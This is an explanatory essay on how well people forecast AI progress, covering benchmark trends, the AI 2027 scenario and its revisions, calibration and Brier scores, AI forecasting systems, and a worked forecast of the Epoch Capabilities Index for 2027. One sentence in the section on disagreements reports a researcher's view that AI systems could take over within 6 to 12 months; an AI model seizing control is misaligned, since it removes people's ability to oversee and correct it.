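Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd did better than most panellists but still forecast a score of only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

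Todd gives two reasons for being too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it can take about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the formula behind capability indexes, steady progress adds the same amount each year to

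ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score. FrontierMath's record went from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, which moves this quantity from −3.9 to −0.4. The same gain again would bring it to 3.1, or a score of 96%. The starting point matters a great deal, because o3 had pushed the record to 24% by the time 2025 began, and a forecaster who started from there would have predicted only 60% for the end of 2026. Still, both answers are far above 32%.

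The time-horizon forecasts imply an odd slowdown after 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which requires doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate. But the median expert expected eight hours only by 2030, which would mean doubling about every three years after 2026. (The two medians may come from different people.) Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups seem to have flattened the trend, much as people do when they continue a rising line by eye.

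On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Anthropic had introduced the model in April, so many panellists were forecasting something a model could probably already do.

The panellists may have expected too much growth in the use of AI at work, even though their forecast looks like another underestimate. The organisers told them that AI assisted 2% of working hours in late 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant a doubling in about a year. The 2% figure was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the revision is right, the share rose by only about 40%.

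### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's models solved another by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down.

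LEAP's experts came closer, but their question was easier because AI only had to solve such a problem or "substantially assist" in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, weeks after OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. Their median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Spread evenly over the years, the median comes to about 6% a year, so even these experts thought a solution in 2026 unlikely. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off".

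Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted in 2025 that AI would solve important open problems this soon. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Navier–Stokes was one of many successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something is always true. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

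Nobody could have forecast this by extending the number of problems solved each year, because AI had solved almost none. Ability can improve steadily for years while the count stays near zero, and then many problems of similar difficulty come within reach at about the same time. FrontierMath scores were some warning, and Todd saw them, but he expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on problems that need a new idea.

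### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Naam compared with OpenAI's internal results, made the opposite error. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast real events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario, which had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, or at a third of the predicted pace. Across all the quantities they could measure, progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

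They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. The new figures probably do reflect faster progress, but according to the update, they had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. One of the mid-2025 predictions had been a clear miss. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 74.5%.

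The average also combines very different results. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research far less than they had predicted. Second Thoughts put the speed-up at 17% of the predicted effect and objected that the 65% grade came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the gap exists mainly because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

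The AI 2027 scenario was somewhat faster than its own team expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Others on the team expected it later still, and the piece suggests reading the scenario as a faster-than-expected case, at about the 80th percentile. Progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace is therefore a fairly good result when compared with what the team expected.

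Their dates have since moved both later and earlier. The table shows medians for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the third from the August update.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
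| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, both authors shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, mostly because of METR's new task set and new models. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

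The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company would prefer such an AI to a team of the world's best human researchers, which makes it a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until 2030.

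They inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A result that unlikely means either that the model was badly wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Several of their methods agree on dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group also published quickly and warned of possible errors. It was reasonable to move some of the way towards 2027, but Lifland moved his forecast by more than two years in three months, which puts a lot of weight on one report.

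### Predictions that came too soon

Some famous predictions about AI failed because they expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records 11 prominent ones, of which five had come due by September. The one success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

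- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better within five years
- Elon Musk, who predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman, who predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

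The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's remark was about how well AI would read scans, but its grade in the ledger is based on jobs. The advice to stop training people assumed that if AI read scans well, fewer radiologists would be needed. A hospital that buys good software may still want a doctor to decide what to do about the result. Musk's prediction assumed that AI and people could be ranked on a single scale, but models that solve famous problems still misread simple pictures.

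Amodei's and Altman's predictions were more ordinary, and look more early than wrong. When a company leader says something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. That rule would have worked fairly well over the past 18 months, though it is easy to find a rule that fits past events.

One success in five is not a fair measure of how well people forecast AI, because the ledger is made up of the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with the earliest dates can be checked first. A 2024 prediction that AI would outsmart everyone by 2025 was proved wrong within two years, but it may be decades before anyone can check a prediction for 2060.

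### Whether everyone was too slow

Todd's review suggests a simple correction, which is to take whatever the experts say and assume that it will happen sooner. Earlier forecasts give this some support. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored on 38 questions. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores that models went on to reach:

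| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these three results were independent, the superforecasters would have given them a combined chance of about 1 in 740. But the same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so this was closer to one mistake than to three. LEAP's questions are linked in the same way, because scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all depend on whether the fast trend since 2024 continued. It did, and nearly every forecast that had allowed for a return to the old trend was too low. If the fast trend had ended in 2025, the same forecasts might have been too high.

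Other forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a survey for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 88% and the best model reached 81%. This group expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than most LEAP panellists expected by the end of 2026. People who volunteer for a survey about benchmarks probably follow them closely, which may have helped more here than a long publication record.

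Older studies are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey of 352 AI scientists six years later and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, people in one tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

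Effects on the wider economy are the clearest exception. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that there has been none. Someone who moved every AI forecast earlier after seeing the benchmark results would have made the economic forecasts less accurate.

The bias may also be shrinking, because forecasters learn. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. By then they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, so the advice to distrust superforecasters on AI may be out of date. Todd's forecasts also improved after 2025. Forecasters can overcorrect, however, as in Cotra's March guess for time horizons. Adjusting a forecast towards faster progress makes sense when it concerns a benchmark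 and its author still uses a pre-2024 trend, but there is much less reason to do so otherwise.

### What forecasters still disagree about

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave it an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The panel answered before the mathematical results of that summer and autumn, so it may give earlier dates next time.

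Those results changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revised forecasts from the same weeks. The most alarming is from Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

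Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil are forecasting slightly different things, because AI could surpass every expert years before it took over all the work.

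Much of the gap depends on whether mathematics is a good guide to work that a computer can't check. Some AI research is easy to check, since a training method either lowers the loss or doesn't. It is harder to judge which experiments are worth running, and each one takes computing power. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for AI research than for management or law. The size of the mathematical surprise is a good reason to widen a forecast's range towards early dates, but a weaker reason to move its median by many years.

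### Politics and economics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that skill at forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to politics, economics and culture, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Nardo's main evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, political persuasion by AI, and an internet split into ideological camps, and these mostly did not happen.

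*AI 2027* has a similar record. It predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Its largest error was in forecasting a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI.

This is a small sample, drawn mostly from one person's forecasts, and the line between technical and political questions isn't always clear. Nardo, for example, counts a prediction about revenue as mostly technical. But the explanation is plausible, because capabilities have followed fairly regular trends, and nobody has such a trend for how Congress will respond to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions like these, so they may be better guides to them than the people who read the METR chart correctly.

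The AI Futures Project has partly avoided the problem. Since August, it has based its dates on the assumption that companies will move as fast as is technically possible. To predict when an automated coder will actually arrive, a reader also has to forecast whether governments or the companies will deliberately slow development.

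## Making a calibrated forecast and keeping score

Anyone who adjusts the AI Futures Project's dates for what governments might do has made a new forecast. They can learn from it only if they write it down in a form that could turn out to be wrong. A careful non-specialist can do that with a spreadsheet and a free evening:

1. Write a question with a date and a source that will settle it.
2. Extend the long-run trend to that date.
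3. Extend the recent trend as a second scenario.
4. Give each scenario a weight. Half each is a reasonable start, with more for the recent trend once it has lasted a couple of years or has a known cause.
5. Widen the range to allow for measurement error and another change of pace.
6. Compare the result with published forecasts. If they are far away, find the assumption that differs before moving towards them.
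7. Write down what would change the estimate, and by how much.

The first step, writing a question that can be settled, is harder than it looks. Nobody can settle "Will AI progress speed up in 2027?", because people will disagree about what counts as speeding up. Wording also changes the answers. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although machines that good could presumably do all the work. Even with the same definition, different framings can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

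### Updating on a new release

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a recent speed-up is lasting, and then a new model scores above the old trend line. Suppose such a score has a 70% chance of occurring if the speed-up is lasting and a 40% chance if it is not. The 40% is high because random errors put nearly half of all scores above the line even when the trend hasn't changed. The 70% isn't much higher because a real speed-up adds little to scores in its first few months.

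In 1,000 such situations, the speed-up would be lasting in 300, and 210 of those would produce a score above the line. Of the 700 where it isn't lasting, 280 would also produce a score above the line. So the speed-up would be lasting in 210 of the 490 cases with a score above the line, or 43%.

For several releases it is easier to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

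new odds = old odds × 0.7/0.4

A 30% chance of a speed-up is odds of 0.43. Each independent release above the line multiplies the odds by 1.75, which raises the chance to 43% after one release, 57% after two and 70% after three. A release on or below the line halves the odds (0.3/0.6), which lowers a 30% chance to 18%. Forecasters who update only on releases above the line will eventually convince themselves of a speed-up whether or not there is one.

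The 70% is right only if each release is independent evidence. Three releases from one developer usually share data and methods. If the first was above the line because of a one-time jump, the next two will probably be above it too, because the developer keeps the gain. Three scores from one test programme can also share an error, as when METR's new task set raised the horizons of several recent models at once.

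To see how much this matters, suppose that half the time the second and third results merely repeat the first, and half the time they are independent. The probability of three scores above the line is then

if lasting: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 0.52

if not: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.23

The odds rise by a factor of about 2.25, which raises the probability from 30% to 49%. Three related releases provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

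### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide on a given day whether to take an umbrella.

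The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each yes-or-no question, take the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and square it. The score is the average:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating your confidence worsens your expected score. If an event really has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25.

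Here is an invented forecaster's record on five real questions about 2026, answered in January of that year:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports an 80% horizon above 2 hours | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| METR reports a 50% horizon above 24 hours | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| A model scores above 75% on FrontierMath | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
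| Over 40% of firms in McKinsey's survey report an effect on profit | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.35, worse than saying 50% every time. But one question accounts for half of the total, and without it the average would be 0.22. The 5% forecast may even have been sensible, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

A handful of questions is too few to judge a forecaster's skill. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each. If the forecaster is calibrated, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. If each event's true chance is only 50%, seven or more will still happen 17% of the time. It takes about 80 questions to measure the true rate to within ten percentage points.

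Small samples can expose gross overconfidence, though. If three of someone's five 90% ranges miss, bad luck is a poor excuse, because that would happen to a calibrated forecaster less than one time in 100. (This again assumes independent questions, which questions about AI seldom are.)

### Why AI was a hard subject for forecasters

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explained why methods that work on elections and wars might not work on AI. People get better at forecasting by making predictions and checking them, but they can't check a prediction about 2040 until 2040. Forecasters may also pick up habits from short-range questions that fail on long-range ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next three months but may be terrible for the next ten years.

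Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Even after the disaster, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 50 years with one disaster, the penalties total 0.98 for the forecaster who always said 2% and 1.00 for the one who always said 0%.

Vague questions were another obstacle. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Their forecasting group even had to define "leading lab", and settled on any lab whose largest training run in the past two years was at least a hundredth the size of the largest anywhere. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers, though this costs more and bores the forecasters.

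The feedback problem has eased since 2023, because AI now changes enough in a few months to settle many questions. Forecasters have results on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament alone. Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and most long-range forecasts are still open. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A later study found a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better) for expert forecasts 25 years ahead, but its questions were about slow-moving variables, so the low score may only mean that little changed. If the events happened 8% of the time, someone who always said 8% would also score about 0.07.

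### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems can now do much of this work. They usually combine language models with software that searches for news. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, gathers recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. AI had already caught up in May on questions about published data, such as share prices. Cassi's system now also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

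The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies accurate market prices will score well without adding any information.

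Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but these are fair criticisms. Its counterexample is weaker. Before a US interest-rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by less than 0.01, and would have earned the worst possible score if there had been no cut.

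FutureEval, a tournament run by Metaculus, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bot team gave to what happened and the probability the professionals gave. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team's average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, while −0.26 means they gave about a quarter of one percent more. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

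These tournaments ask mainly about the next few months. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to forecasting AI progress. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The researchers asked six models whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Some descriptions were of real advances, and others had been altered to describe things that hadn't happened. The models were much too confident and were right about half the time in every field, including AI. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

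The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. In April 2026, the record score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

Part of this lateness comes from the study's design. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it doesn't count a model as too early when the model expected an advance in 2025 that still hasn't happened. The yes-or-no questions are also about very specific findings, which are harder to foresee than a benchmark score.

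Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the people answered after many of the events had happened, so they may have half-remembered some of the news. None of the models in the study is as strong as the best models of autumn 2026, and none had all the components of a system like Cassi's. The study is still a good reason not to assume that the success of today's best forecasting systems on other questions carries over to AI, though it doesn't show that they would fail there.

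### Using machines, markets and averages

A non-specialist can get more from an AI system's research than from its final probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that such a system can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. One from Preseen, a company that de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. But these systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be overconfident in their reasoning. A sensible approach is to ask for the past values of a measure, check a few at the source, and then ask for the best arguments that the forecast is wrong. It is better not to mention one's own estimate or a market price first, because the system may shift its answer towards that number.

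In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30%. Anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price, but this incentive is weak for distant events. A contract that costs 95 cents and is certain to pay a dollar in five years earns about 1% a year, less than most savings accounts, so even well-informed traders may leave the price wrong. Small markets and play-money markets give people even less reason to correct mistakes.

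Averaging several forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that the forecasters share. If the errors of n forecasters have the same spread σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

spread of the average's error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging ten forecasts cuts the spread of the average's error by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten cuts it by only 26%, and averaging a million by only 29%. Asking three chatbots that learned from much the same text therefore helps much less than asking three independent experts. Weak forecasters can also make an average worse. In FutureEval's summer season, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

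### A forecast for the end of 2027

**The question.** What will be the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as shown on Epoch AI's ECI page on 31 December 2027?

The question needs a rule for changes to the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes one such change, and even ordinary revisions move scores. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by 23 October it had become 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The forecast accepts ordinary revisions. If Epoch AI changes the scale itself, the final score x should be converted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

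converted score = 130 + 20 × (x − Sonnet's new score) / (GPT-5's new score − Sonnet's new score)

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record score rose from 126.2 to 162.5 on Epoch AI's figures, or about 11 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and it stood at 168 on 12 November 2026, 1.13 years before the end of 2027. Continuing from 168, the slower pace gives 181 at the end of 2027 and the faster one gives 184. The faster trend gets three-quarters of the weight because it has lasted more than two years and has a fairly well understood cause, so the forecast is 183.

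Two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the central estimate at 183. The first is for the possibility that the whole industry sped up again in October 2025, to about 18 points a year, which would make the answer 188. A 30% chance of that was a fair starting guess, but GPT-6 Astra then landed on the old trend line rather than above it, which lowers the chance to 18%. This possibility adds about one point to the estimate. The second adjustment subtracts about one point, because the record on any given day is usually a few weeks old and so tends to lag behind the trend.

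**The range.** The pace could easily change during the year, which might move the result by about 4 points. The error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, judging by Claude Fable 5's 90% interval of 159 to 166. Revisions might add another 2. Together these give a standard deviation of √(4² + 2² + 2²), or about 5 points, and an 80% range of 177 to 189. But doubling the pace would add 16 points, while halving it would remove only 8, so the top of the range should be raised to 191.

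| Record on 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 175 or more | 95% |
| 180 or more | 75% |
| 185 or more | 35% |
| 190 or more | 15% |

These four forecasts will have an average Brier score of 0.05 if the record turns out to be 183, and 0.30 if it turns out to be 191. All four depend on the same number, so they count as one test of the forecaster.

The closest published forecasts for comparison are for the end of 2026. In April, prices in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. The trend now points to about 170, and Cotra's January forecast was 169. Traders seem to have expected too much, so I wouldn't raise the 2027 forecast to match their optimism. As a rough check against METR's data, a rise from 168 to 183 would correspond to three doublings of the time horizon at Epoch AI's original rate, and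 a doubling time of 4.3 months would give 3.2 doublings.

A score of 183 would not mean that AI could do most office jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

**What would change the forecast.** On this forecast, the record should be about 176 at the end of June 2027. If it is 181 or more, every threshold in the table should go up by four points, or by only two if all the unusually high scores come from one company. If it is 171 or less, the thresholds should go down by four. If a law or an agreement between companies delays the release of the strongest models by three months, that alone should take off three or four points, even if the companies' internal models keep improving as fast as before.
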